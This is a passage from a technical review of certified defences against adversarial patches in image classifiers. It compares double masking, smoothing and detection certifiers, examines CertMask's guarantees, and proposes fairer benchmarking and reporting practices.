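Exhaustive search over all mask pairs minimises an upper bound on the certificate's failure rate on the training images. Greedy Cutout approximates this search and can underestimate the worst loss. Interval bounds can overestimate the damage a patch could do but never underestimate it, so a low loss proves that a training image is safe.

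Training on random pairs, as Saxena and colleagues do, is further from the certificate because it minimises the average loss instead of the worst.

Matching the training loss more closely to the certificate doesn't always help. All-patch training beat the sampled versions for interval bounds, but for double masking, exhaustive search had no such advantage over greedy search. One possible reason is that two masks can hide a whole object, while a 5 × 5 patch hides far less, so the network is more likely to be able to learn to handle the patch's worst position.

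### Why large ImageNet networks don't use certificate losses

The effect of the loss is reasonably well isolated for interval bounds and double masking. BagCert introduced its loss together with a new architecture and a tighter proof, so the loss's separate contribution remains unknown. BagCert also seems to be the only patch defence trained on a vote margin at ImageNet scale, using a specially built network of eight residual blocks.

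With 1,000 classes, training with the margin loss alone tended to get stuck at a solution where the scores were almost the same for every class and location. Metzen and Yatsura therefore added a second loss term that rewards the network for concentrating its votes on one class. They did not need this term on CIFAR-10.

Interval bounds are harder to scale. Random sampling could handle the 37,249 positions of a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, but the bounds would still be loose in deep networks. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their defence was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Later research has improved interval-bound training, and Kaulen and colleagues report that it still gives the best results in certified training against small changes to every pixel, despite its loose bounds. Its main drawback remains, however: they also report that the resulting networks generally perform far worse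 on clean images than normally trained ones. The method also relies on special starting weights and a slow increase in the size of the intervals, so a developer probably could not simply apply it to a pretrained vision transformer.

Developers of masking defences have little reason to train with a loss built from the certificate, because they can certify a pretrained network after ordinary fine-tuning. Work from 2025 and 2026 still takes this approach. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with Cutout. *MRCert* (2026) used the training scripts from *PATCHCURE* on images with one or two masks, and tested both certifiers on the same network. No patch defence from these two years seems to have trained a large ImageNet backbone on interval bounds or a vote margin, so it is still unknown whether such a loss would add anything to good pretraining and occlusion training.

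## Experiments that change the certification method

Researchers can certify the same trained network in several ways and compare the results. Because the weights stay the same, any difference in certified accuracy comes from the certification method. These differences range from about 5 to 20 percentage points, which is as much as training often contributes. Some of the largest arise because the methods provide different guarantees.

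### Mask count and training in one experiment

Double masking can use a few large masks or many small ones. Saha and colleagues certified their networks with 9 masks and with 36, so their results show the effects of both training and mask count. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on ImageNet with a 3% patch. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

| Network | Random Cutout, 9 masks | Random Cutout, 36 masks | Greedy Cutout, 9 masks | Greedy Cutout, 36 masks |
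|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 52.5 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| ResNet | 45.8 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 49.8 | 55.0 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Greedy Cutout trains on the masks with the highest loss. For ViT-B, it adds 5.2 points over Random Cutout with 9 masks and 4.2 with 36. Increasing the number of masks from 9 to 36 adds 5.6 points after Random Cutout and 4.6 after Greedy Cutout. Both changes together add 9.8 points, slightly less than the 10.8 expected if neither affected the other. For the two convolutional networks, the combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains.

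A developer could therefore get about the same certified accuracy from ViT-B by training on harder masks (57.7%) or by using more masks (58.1%). Greedy Cutout slows training, which happens only once, whereas the finer grid requires at least 36 classifications instead of 9 for every image the defence processes.

The relative gains from Greedy Cutout and extra masks depend on the patch size. Against a 1% patch, Greedy Cutout adds at most one point for ViT-B, while the extra masks add more than six. One reason is that the coarse grid wastes more area on small patches. Going from 9 to 36 masks reduces the mask width by about 38% for a 1% patch, but only by 31% for a 3% patch. The ResNet, however, still gains more than four points from Greedy Cutout against a 1% patch.

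The effect of mask count can be much larger than five points. Xiang and colleagues certified one vision transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images using 4 to 36 masks. Certified accuracy against a 2% patch rose from 44.3% with 4 masks to 62.2% with 36, while the time per image rose from 79 to 672 milliseconds. With four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide, and a pair can hide 63% of the image. The gains flatten as the number of masks grows, because the masks cannot be smaller than the patch.

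The best training masks also depend on the certifier. Saha and colleagues trained one ResNet with Greedy Cutout on the nine large masks alone, and another on the 36 small ones. On ImageNet, the network trained on large masks was 1.6 points ahead when both were certified with 9 masks, but the network trained on small masks was 2.6 points ahead with 36. On SVHN, its lead with 36 masks was 5.4 points. Comparing the two mask sets using only one of these networks would have slightly favoured the set it was trained on.

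### Masking inside the network

Double masking is slow because the whole network has to process every masked image. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues avoid most of this work by moving the masks into the network:

1. The early layers process the image once. Their attention is restricted to small groups of image blocks, so the patch can corrupt only a few features.
2. The defence calculates how many features a patch of the assumed size can reach, and builds masks large enough to cover them.
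3. The remaining layers, which have unrestricted attention, classify the features under these masks, following the rules of double masking.

The developer chooses the layer at which masking starts. If masking starts before the first of the 12 attention layers, the defence is essentially PatchCleanser. If it starts after the last, only an averaging step and a simple classifier have to run repeatedly, which takes almost no time.

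All the transformers in this experiment started from the same masked-autoencoder weights and followed the same fine-tuning recipe, which applied random masks at the layer where the certifier later applies its own. The table shows the two extremes for a 2% patch on ImageNet. The undefended ViT-B processes 192 images per second.

| Attention groups | Most of the grid a pair of masks hides | Certified accuracy, masking first (%) | Images per second | Certified accuracy, masking last (%) | Images per second |
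|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel columns | 57% | 47.8 | 19.7 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| 16-pixel columns | 43% | 53.8 | 8.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 |
| 32-pixel squares | 16% | 61.6 | 2.0 | 46.8 | 158.1 |

When masking comes first, no layer needs restricted attention, so the network is an ordinary ViT-B in all three rows. The rows differ mainly in the shape of the masks. Column masks run the full height of the image and hide far more of it than square masks do, which lowers accuracy by up to 13.8 points. But the defence needs fewer column masks, so it runs up to ten times as fast.

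Moving the masks to the last layer makes the defence between 10 and 80 times faster, but it also changes the network by restricting attention in all 12 layers. This lowers accuracy by 3.6 points with the wide columns and 14.8 with the squares, where each feature depends on the smallest area. Even without a defence, the network with square groups labels only 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary transformer. The certifier's speed depends on this less accurate architecture, so attributing the whole loss to either the certifier or the network would be arbitrary.

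*PATCHCURE* and PatchGuard, an earlier defence with small receptive fields, can both use BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 whose features depend on small squares of the image. PatchGuard certifies 26.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, and *PATCHCURE* certifies 44.1% with its smallest BagNet. Some of this gain probably comes from training, because Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard with its published weights but trained their own BagNets from scratch with a newer recipe. Clean accuracy also rose, from 54.6% to 65.4%. Running PatchGuard's aggregation rule on the new weights would show how much of the 18-point gain comes from double masking.

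### Smoothing and double masking on similar transformers

The same experiments compare double masking with derandomised smoothing better than the original PatchCleanser results did, because the networks are much more alike. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues list three smoothing defences built on transformers, with certified accuracies of 38.2%, 40.4% and 41.7%. PatchCleanser certifies 61.1% with the transformer trained for *PATCHCURE*, one point below its original result, which used more pretraining data.

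The fairest comparison is between PatchCleanser and *ViP*, the smoothing defence with 40.4%. Both use a ViT-B-sized transformer and start from masked-autoencoder weights. The gap is still 20.7 points, so better architecture or pretraining can't explain it.

The recipes still differ in fine-tuning. *ViP* fine-tuned its network on narrow strips, while PatchCleanser used images with random masks and a different schedule. Xiang and colleagues also copied *ViP*'s accuracy from its paper instead of training the network themselves. Making the fine-tuning identical would only favour one of the certifiers. More careful tuning might bring smoothing a few points closer, but *ViP* gained only about one point from twice as much fine-tuning, so a gain of 20 points seems unrealistic. Double masking more likely leads because it hides much less of the image.

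In another comparison in *MRCert*, all the defences use the transformer from *PATCHCURE* as their base model. The smoothing defence, VOT, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch, and *PATCHCURE* certifies 53.4%. For a 16-pixel patch, the figures are 50.9% and 63.5%. The gap is about 12 points instead of 20, perhaps because *PATCHCURE* used column masks here. Its 53.4% is close to the result for 16-pixel columns in its own paper. If VOT ran on weights fine-tuned for masks instead of strips, the true gap would be even smaller.

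VOT comes from CrossCert, a defence that Zhou, Wei and colleagues published in 2024. CrossCert detects attacks by comparing the predictions of different recovery defences. The figures above are for VOT alone, which recovers the label, so they are comparable with those for double masking but not with CrossCert's detection results.

### Detection with the same masks

Minority Reports, which raises an alarm when its one-mask predictions disagree, guarantees only detection. If the network labels every one-mask version of the clean image correctly, no patch can make this rule return a wrong label. At least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct prediction, so the predictions either all agree on the correct label or disagree and raise the alarm.

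This certificate requires correct labels under single masks, not pairs, and is therefore easier to obtain. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same mask set on ImageNet. Against a 2% patch, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images and PatchCleanser 62.1%. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues swapped the two procedures in their fastest networks, with the following results:

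| Attention groups, masking last | Recovery by double masking (%) | Detection by Minority Reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-pixel columns | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| 16-pixel columns | 47.1 | 63.5 |
| 32-pixel squares | 46.8 | 59.5 |

Certifying detection instead of recovery, which is a weaker guarantee, raises certified accuracy by 12 to 21 points. The gain is largest for the wide columns, where a second mask hides the most additional information. Detection also reverses the order of the three networks. Wide columns are the worst for recovery and the best for detection, so a network chosen for one certificate may be a poor choice for the other.

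Detection also lowers clean accuracy if false alarms count as errors. The strict version of Minority Reports is then correct only on images where every masked prediction is right, so its clean accuracy equals its certified accuracy, 74.3%. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy is 83.9%. Relaxing the alarm rule reduces false alarms but lowers certified accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues compared the defences at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified around 60%. At that setting, PatchCleanser gives the stronger guarantee with about the same clean and certified accuracy.

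### Certificates for images that may already be patched

A recovery certificate normally requires a clean image with a known label, but a deployed model receives images that have no label and may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (October 2026) is designed to give a certificate for such images.

The true label is unknown, so the certificate must refer to the label that the defence returns. It guarantees that no additional patch of the allowed size could change that label. If the input is a patched copy of a clean image, restoring the original pixels counts as such a patch, so the defence must return the same label for the clean image. The attacker therefore can't have changed the label, though the defence may still have misclassified the clean image.

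PatchCleanser's double masking can't certify the label of an image once a patch has changed the network's prediction. Its test would require the network to predict the same label with no mask and under every pair of masks, but a mask that hides the patch restores the original prediction, which differs from the unmasked one. PatchCleanser may still return the right label for such an image.

*MRCert* handles the problem by testing with more masks, because its proof must allow for both a patch that may already be in the image and another that an attacker could add. For an apparently clean input, the network's label must stay the same under every combination of three masks. For an apparently patched input, there must be a mask such that, once it is applied, adding any combination of three more does not change the label. If a clean image's label stays the same under every combination of four masks,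 the defence is guaranteed to certify the image both before and after any allowed patch is added.

The researchers applied these tests and double masking to the same network. The table gives the share of clean ImageNet images that have the correct label and pass each test.

| Test | 16-pixel patch (%) | 32-pixel patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of masks (*PATCHCURE*) | 63.5 | 53.4 |
| Every combination of three (*MRCert*) | 57.8 | 39.5 |
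| Every combination of four (*MRCert*) | 38.7 | 15.6 |

The combinations include repeated masks, so any image that passes a test in this table also passes the ones above it. Scores fall down the table because the guarantees get stronger, which doesn't mean that *MRCert* is a worse certifier. Ranking by certified accuracy alone would put *PATCHCURE* first, although *PATCHCURE* can't certify any successfully attacked image.

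The researchers confirmed this difference on 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches optimised to fool the network. Among the images where the attack succeeded, *MRCert* returned a correct and certified label for 35.1%, and *PATCHCURE* for none. Smoothing can also give such certificates, but VOT certified fewer images both before and after patching, at 30.5% for the smaller patch and 12.1% for the larger. These comparisons favour *MRCert* when an operator needs to know whether to trust a particular answer, and *PATCHCURE* when the defence only has to return the right label as often as possible.

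### CertMask's single round of masks

CertMask (November 2025) appears to be the largest recent improvement from a new certifier. Using a vision transformer fine-tuned with Random Cutout, Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy is also slightly higher, at 84.5%. They say CertMask achieves certified recovery with one round of masking instead of two.

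The masks overlap so that k of them hide the patch wherever it is. The main experiments use k = 6, and the decision rule is as follows:

1. If all the masked predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and some class has exactly k votes, return that class.
3. Otherwise, return the class with the most votes.

The idea behind the second step is that the k masks hiding the patch will all vote for the correct class, while the attacker controls the other votes. If the attacker makes all the others wrong, the correct class has exactly k votes and the rule can identify it.

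However, an attacker doesn't have to make all the other votes wrong. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the experiments, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the image shows a dog. The six masks that hide the patch and one other mask vote "dog", and the remaining 1,169 vote "cat". No class has exactly six votes, so the rule returns the majority label, "cat".

This is probably not rare. Neighbouring masks are only about five pixels apart horizontally and eight vertically, so many of them hide nearly all of the patch. The thin strip left visible will often be too small to fool the network. The correct class would then get more than six votes without any effort by the attacker, and the second step would fail to find it.

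Even the number six is unreliable. Lyu and colleagues write in some places that exactly k masks cover the patch and in others that at least k do. In the printed layout, rows of masks start every eight pixels, and a 48-pixel mask has 16 pixels to spare around a 32-pixel patch. If the top of the patch lines up with the top of a row, three rows cover it instead of two. At least nine masks then vote for the correct class, and an attacker who controls all the others wins by a majority.

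The attacker can also exploit the second step directly by giving a wrong class exactly six votes. For example, if the correct class has seven votes, "fox" has six and "cat" has the rest, the rule returns "fox" as the certified prediction.

The theorems in the paper and its supplement do not exclude these cases, because none of them proves that the voting rule returns the correct label. They establish when a mask fully covers a patch, how many masks are needed for a given amount of coverage, and how close one of the layouts comes to the minimum. The paper describes the coverage condition as sufficient for certification, but it doesn't explain how it decides which test images count as certified.

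### What CertMask's accuracy probably measures

A natural test for a single round of masks is whether the network labels the clean image correctly under each mask. Passing it would be enough to certify detection, as in Minority Reports, but can't be enough to certify recovery, whatever voting rule the defence uses.

The two speed-limit signs differ only in squares A and B. If these squares are too far apart for one mask to hide both, a good network can label both signs correctly whichever single mask is applied. Both signs would then pass the test, although at most one of them can have a valid recovery certificate.

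Several results suggest that CertMask's figures come from a single-mask test. Its reported 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports achieves with PatchCleanser's masks and a similar transformer. CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide instead of 64, which could explain the difference.

Certified accuracy also changes with k as expected from a single-mask test. Against a 3% patch, it falls from 78.6% with k = 1 to 74.0% with k = 6, apart from a small rise at k = 5. The number of masks grows from 196 to 1,080 by the paper's formula, so the network has many more chances to make a mistake. Clean accuracy rises as k increases. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a larger k reducing the number of masks, which contradicts their formula. A more likely explanation is that with k = 1, a single mistaken vote for some class on a clean image can be enough for the second step to return that class.

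The results for "replicated tiling" are even harder to reconcile with recovery. This version uses each mask six times in the same position. The repeats produce the same image and the same prediction, so they add no information, and clean and certified accuracy are identical to those for k = 1. An attacker who gets one distinct masked image labelled "cat" gives that class six votes, the same number that the correct class gets from the mask hiding the patch. The rule cannot choose between them, yet this version has the highest reported certified accuracy, 78.6%.

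The figures for large patches support the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask has a certified accuracy of about 66.8% against a patch 130 pixels wide, which covers a third of the image. An attacker with that much space could often cover the object completely and paste in a picture of another one, and a recovery defence would still have to identify the hidden object. Xiang and colleagues certified 20.5% of images with PatchCleanser against a smaller patch, 112 pixels wide. The 66.8% also fits poorly with CertMask's certified accuracy of 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, because hiding a 130-pixel patch takes larger masks, which should make certification harder.

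None of this proves how Lyu and colleagues calculated their results. They may have checked another property of the network that makes the voting rule safe. But without such a property and a proof that it suffices, the 75.5% can't count as certified recovery, and the 13.4-point lead over PatchCleanser isn't evidence of a better certifier.

If the figure comes from a single-mask test, it would be valid for a detector that raises an alarm whenever the masked predictions disagree. It should then be compared with the figure for Minority Reports, which it beats by about one point. Replacing the vote with an alarm would also lower clean accuracy from 84.5% to 75.5% if false alarms count as errors. The claimed saving in computation would also need rechecking, because PatchCleanser needs at most 666 distinct two-mask images, while CertMask's single round has 1,176 masked images at the settings for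 its main result.

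## Published tables and the design of a fair comparison

A table of scores from several papers can show that one complete defence certifies more images than another, but rarely why, because the rows usually differ in network, training and test conditions as well as in certifier. Research on small-norm attacks, which change every pixel by a tiny amount, has the same problem, but researchers there have retrained the older methods under equal conditions, and their results offer some guidance for patch defences.

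### Two certifiers and two backbones

As an example, the table shows the best-known results on ImageNet with a 2% patch. It combines the certified accuracies (%) of Salman and colleagues for derandomised smoothing with those of Xiang and colleagues for PatchCleanser's double masking, and adds the differences in percentage points.

| Certifier | ResNet | ViT-B | Gain from ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
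| Derandomised smoothing | 18.3 | 38.3 | 20.0 |
| Double masking | 53.0 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| Gain from double masking | 34.7 | 23.8 | |

Changing both the certifier and the backbone raises certified accuracy by 43.8 points. If the certifier changes first, it adds 34.7 points and the backbone adds the remaining 9.1. If the backbone changes first, it adds 20.0 points and the certifier adds 23.8. The certifier's share of the gain, calculated from the same four results, is 79% in the first case and 54% in the second.

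The accounts differ because the gains from the two changes partly overlap. Smoothing hides most of the image, and ViT-B handles that far better than a ResNet does. Double masking hides much less, so with it the ResNet can already handle many images that would require ViT-B under smoothing. Starting from the smoothed ResNet, the gains from making each change alone add up to 54.7 points, which is 10.9 more than the gain from making both.

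Averaging the two orders would credit the certifier with about 29 points and the backbone with about 15, or two thirds and one third of the gain. This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff. The convention is reasonable, but the average doesn't correspond to any experiment, because in these results switching to double masking adds either 34.7 or 23.8 points, depending on the backbone.

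The answer also depends on the scale. Switching from smoothing to double masking removes 42% of the uncertified images with the ResNet and 39% with ViT-B, while switching from the ResNet to ViT-B removes 24% under smoothing and 19% under double masking. The two changes look almost independent on this scale. Neither scale is more correct, so any exact percentage of the progress credited to the certifier depends mostly on which scale is used.

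### How far each result could move

The table also presents the two ResNets as the same network, and the two transformers likewise. Without a defence, Salman and colleagues' ResNet and ViT-B classify about 76% and 82% of ImageNet images correctly, while PatchCleanser's reach 82% and 85%. Part of the certifier's apparent effect therefore comes from better starting weights, especially for the ResNet.

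The two groups also fine-tuned their networks differently. Each chose its own masking and schedule, and both tuned some networks more thoroughly than others. The next table gives a lower and a higher published result (%) for each combination, and the main training difference between them.

| Combination | Lower result | Higher result | Main difference in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 14.0 | 27 | early stopping and wider strips |
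| Smoothing, ViT-B | 28.7 | 40.3 | pretraining and fine-tuning schedule |
| Double masking, ResNet | 41.6 | 58.9 | no occlusion training, or Greedy Cutout |
| Double masking, ViT-B | 59.4 | 63.1 | no occlusion training, or Greedy Cutout |

Double masking leads smoothing by at least 14 points with the same type of backbone, whichever of these results are compared. The transformer's lead over the ResNet is less secure, shrinking to 1.7 points under smoothing and 0.5 under double masking when the lower transformer result is compared with the higher ResNet result. These extreme comparisons pair a poorly trained network with a well-trained one, so they show how fragile the evidence is but don't measure the true effect.

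Using the higher result everywhere gives more reasonable estimates. Double masking then adds 31.9 points with the ResNet and 22.8 with ViT-B, while switching from the ResNet to ViT-B adds 13.3 points under smoothing and 4.2 under double masking.

The overlap between the two changes is even harder to estimate. Replacing only the smoothed ResNet's 18.3% with 27% cuts the overlap from 10.9 points to 2.2, while using the higher result in all four places raises it to 9.1 points. Published tables therefore support the claim that double masking certifies many more images than smoothing, but they can't show how strongly its advantage depends on the backbone.

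### Other differences between rows

Authors often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the defences. Saha and colleagues list derandomised smoothing at 14.0% on ImageNet, the same figure as in PatchCleanser's table, although Salman and colleagues had reached 18.3% with a ResNet-50 and the same proof. The same table lists a smoothed ViT-B at 38.2%. A reader comparing those two rows would attribute a 24-point gain to the transformer, more than twice its lead over a ResNet-50 trained on wider strips.

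A score can also be given the wrong patch size when it is copied from one paper to another. Salman and colleagues list three older defences at 9.3%, 56.2% and 57.7% on CIFAR-10 against a 4 × 4 patch. PatchCleanser's table has the same three figures for a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, which is 5 × 5. Levine and Feizi, who developed one of these defences, used a 5 × 5 patch in their own tests, so the size in PatchCleanser's table is probably correct. If so, Salman and colleagues compared their networks on a smaller patch with baselines on a larger one, which exaggerates the improvement.

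Other researchers cannot retrain a defence that has no public code, such as BagCert, which trains directly on its vote margin. Xiang and colleagues obtained BagCert's results from its authors and list 22.7% on ImageNet, while Salman and colleagues took 22.9% from the paper. This small discrepancy hardly matters, but the comparison is unfair because it still uses BagCert's 2021 network and training, while later researchers have applied smoothing to a transformer and improved the fine-tuning.

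A single table row sometimes describes several defences. Both tables list PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 32.3%, 26.0% and 19.7% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Salman and colleagues note that each figure comes from a separate model, which certifies nothing against larger patches. Their smoothed ViT-B reaches certified accuracies of 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% for the same patch sizes with one network and one inference rule.

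PatchCleanser also has a separate configuration for each patch size, though the network stays the same. Its masks for a 3% patch also cover every smaller patch. For a defender who expects patches of up to 3%, the relevant comparison is therefore between PatchCleanser's 59.0% and smoothing's 34.3%. PatchCleanser's higher scores for smaller patches don't apply, because masks built for a 1% patch, for example, guarantee nothing against a 3% patch. Masks built for a much larger patch, 64 × 64 pixels, lower certified accuracy to 46.1%, even if the actual patch has only a quarter of that area.

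Image size is another hidden difference. PatchCleanser enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, two older defences enlarge them to 192 × 192, and the original versions of smoothing and BagCert keep them at 32 × 32. Enlarging adds no information about the object, but it lets PatchCleanser fine-tune networks pretrained on ImageNet. Some of its large lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from pretraining.

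Some experiments use only a small part of the test set. For the same vision transformer, 2% patch and 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 62.1% on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 62.2% on 5,000, 63.6% on 1,000 and 63.2% on 500. If a new method were tested on one of the smaller subsets and an old one on the full set, readers could not tell whether a one-point gain came from the method or from the choice of images.

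Reruns differ even on the full test set. When Saha and colleagues repeated PatchCleanser's ImageNet experiment, their ResNet certified 54.3% of images against a 2% patch, up from 53.0%, and their transformer certified 61.2%, down from 62.1%. These small changes go in opposite directions, so the transformer's lead drops from 9.1 points to 6.9.

Published running times for derandomised smoothing vary widely. Xiang and colleagues measured 4,740 milliseconds per ImageNet image, processing one image at a time. Salman and colleagues measured 149.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, or 146 milliseconds each. Batch size and hardware probably explain most of this 32-fold difference, so running times from separate papers can't be combined in one ranking.

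### Retuned baselines for small-norm attacks

In the small-norm problem, an attacker may change every pixel by at most a fixed amount, such as 2/255 of the brightness range. Researchers have compared training methods for this problem on the same datasets for years, usually with scores copied from earlier papers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reran the methods with the same code library, network design and verifier, and tuned them systematically.

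The table gives certified accuracy (%) for four of the methods, as first published and after retuning. IBP trains on interval bounds, and CROWN-IBP tightens those bounds. SABR computes interval bounds over only a small part of the attacker's range, and MTL-IBP combines the interval-bound loss with a loss on attacked images. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: published | CIFAR-10, 2/255: retuned | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: published | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: retuned |
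|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.9 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54.0 | 57.1 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| SABR | 62.8 | 63.6 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.2 | 64.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 |

On CIFAR-10, retuning raised the two older methods by about three points each and the two newer ones by about one. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4, so most of the improvement did not come from tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, retuning moved CROWN-IBP (2020) from 2.5 points behind SABR (2023) to 1.2 points ahead.

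Some of these gains came from fixing the code. Mao and colleagues found that several implementations mishandled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a group of images. A paper's description of its method would not normally reveal such an error, so researchers who copy its scores can include the effects of bugs without knowing it.

The retuned results also have a weakness, because the tuning often raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. The gain could reflect a different trade-off between the two rather than a better method.

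Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which neither measure can rise without the other falling. They gave every method 300 trials per benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and plain IBP was among the best where clean accuracy was high, which a single score per method would not have shown.

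They also measured the effect of a common shortcut, choosing training settings by their test-set scores. Settings chosen on a separate validation set always gave a worse front. Some of that difference may arise because the validation set took a fifth of the training images. But the shortcut is still unsafe, since it favours settings that happen to suit those test images.

Certifiers are easier to compare for patch defences in one respect, because double masking and smoothing need only a fixed number of classifications and their scores don't depend on a time limit. Small-norm certified accuracy depends partly on how long the verifier may run on each image, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has a benchmark of 60 difficult problems from networks trained with MTL-IBP, and its organisers describe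 verification as a growing bottleneck.

Mao and colleagues leave patch attacks out of their benchmark, and nobody seems to have built an equivalent for patch defences. Patch defences may need one more than small-norm methods do, because better training nearly doubled the smoothed ResNet-50's certified accuracy, a far larger change than retuning brought to any small-norm method in the table.

### Checking the proof and the guarantee

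A fair comparison should start with the proofs, because a certifier without a valid one, such as CertMask, can outscore every sound defence.

Researchers can test many inference rules without a network. They choose a few masks and labels, assume correct predictions wherever a mask hides the patch, and let the attacker choose all the other predictions. With three masks, double masking has six distinct pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If only one mask hides the patch, the three pairs that include it give the correct label and the attacker controls the other three. With three possible labels, the attacker has 27 combinations to choose from, and double masking returns the correct label for all of them. Such a test can expose a faulty rule in seconds, but it can't prove that a rule works for every mask set.

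Researchers should also check that the masks cover every patch position, which is the first step in PatchCleanser's certification procedure. For a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, its formula gives masks 64 pixels wide that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first mask hides any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, the second any that starts between 33 and 65, and so on.

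A small programming error can break this coverage. If the masks were 63 pixels wide, none of them would fully hide a patch that starts at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131. In two dimensions, no mask would fully cover the patch at 1,528 of the 37,249 possible positions. Certified accuracy would probably rise slightly, because smaller masks hide less of the object, and readers could not detect the error from the score.

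The threat model should specify whether the attacker applies the patch before or after the image is enlarged. PatchCleanser enlarges CIFAR-10 images by bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from several neighbouring original pixels. A patch the size of 5 × 5 original pixels covers 35 × 35 pixels if it is applied after enlargement. If it is applied before, interpolation can spread its influence over about 55 × 55 pixels, and masks designed for 35 pixels might leave part of this area uncovered. Copying each original pixel into its own 7 × 7 block would avoid the problem.

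The defences must also be tested against the same attacker, because the choice of attacker can favour one certifier. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels and 49.8% against every rectangle of up to that area. Smoothing with vertical strips would certify none against those rectangles, because a horizontal line two pixels high across the whole image covers less than 1% of the pixels but touches every strip. A comparison that allows only square patches would not show this weakness.

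A fair comparison must compare defences with the same type of guarantee. Recovery and detection scores therefore belong in separate tables, and certificates that remain valid for images that may already contain a patch should also be listed separately.

### Crossing recipes with certifiers

To separate the effects of training and certification, researchers need to train several networks and run every certifier on each, because a comparison on a single network favours the certifier that network was trained for.

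The two ResNets that Saha and colleagues trained on the 9-mask and 36-mask grids show how much this can change a comparison. The table gives their certified accuracy in per cent on ImageNet with a 3% patch.

| Training masks | Certified with 9 masks | Certified with 36 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| 36 | 50.0 | 57.6 |

The finer grid adds 3.4 points on the first network and 7.6 on the second. If each grid uses the network trained for it, the gain is 6.0 points. The 6.0 figure is the most useful to a developer, who would normally train for the certifier in use. The other two figures show how much of the gain depends on the match between training and certification.

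The mismatch would probably be much larger for smoothing and double masking, because their training images differ far more. Researchers should report these mismatched results but shouldn't use them to rank the certifiers.

A basic experiment could start with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S, pretrained on the same images and tuned with equal care. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of each on strips and another on masked images, then certify all four networks by both smoothing and double masking. Differences between results from the same certifier would come from the network and its training. Comparing the best result for each certifier would show what a better certifier adds when each is used with a suitably trained network.

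Equal tuning requires a fixed budget for each combination of backbone and certifier. The tuning should cover every setting that can change the results, including the strip width and the training masks. The budget should be measured in computation instead of epochs, so that a method that needs less computation per epoch, such as Random Cutout, gets more trials or longer training than Greedy Cutout.

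Researchers should choose the settings on validation images that are not used in training or the final test. The best validation score will still usually be too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. If 20 settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1.1 points, the best would appear about two points better than it really was. Testing all the settings on the same images reduces this bias by making the errors more alike, but removing it requires testing the chosen setting on new images.

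Baselines need occlusion training as well, which the traffic-sign study's baseline lacked.

### Reporting accuracy and cost together

A developer can often raise certified accuracy by accepting lower clean accuracy or slower predictions, so a table should report all three. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues note that many defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation per prediction as an undefended network. Two defences with similar certified accuracy may therefore suit very different uses.

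Reporting a defence only at its default setting can also misrepresent it. With all 224 strips, Salman and colleagues' smoothed ViT-B certifies 38.3% of images against a 2% patch and takes 31.5 seconds per batch. With only every tenth strip, it certifies 36.9% and takes 3.2 seconds. Quoting only the first setting would make smoothing look about ten times slower than it needs to be, when the faster setting lowers certified accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

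A plot with several settings per defence would be fairer. Researchers could vary the number and width of the strips for smoothing, and the number of masks for double masking. One defence is clearly better if it has higher clean and certified accuracy at every level of compute. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the application.

Researchers should measure all running times on the same hardware with the same batch size. Timings for single images and for large batches are both useful, because a car's computer has to classify each image as it arrives, while a service that checks uploaded photographs can process many at once. Researchers should also report how much computation training takes, because some developers may be unable to run a recipe that needs ten times as much.

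Certification takes substantial computation, but not enough to justify copying old scores. Running all 666 mask pairs on 50,000 images takes about 33 million classifications, or fewer if the certifier stops at each image's first wrong label. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet take the equivalent of about 38 million, counting a training step on one image as three classifications.

### Sampling error and paired tests

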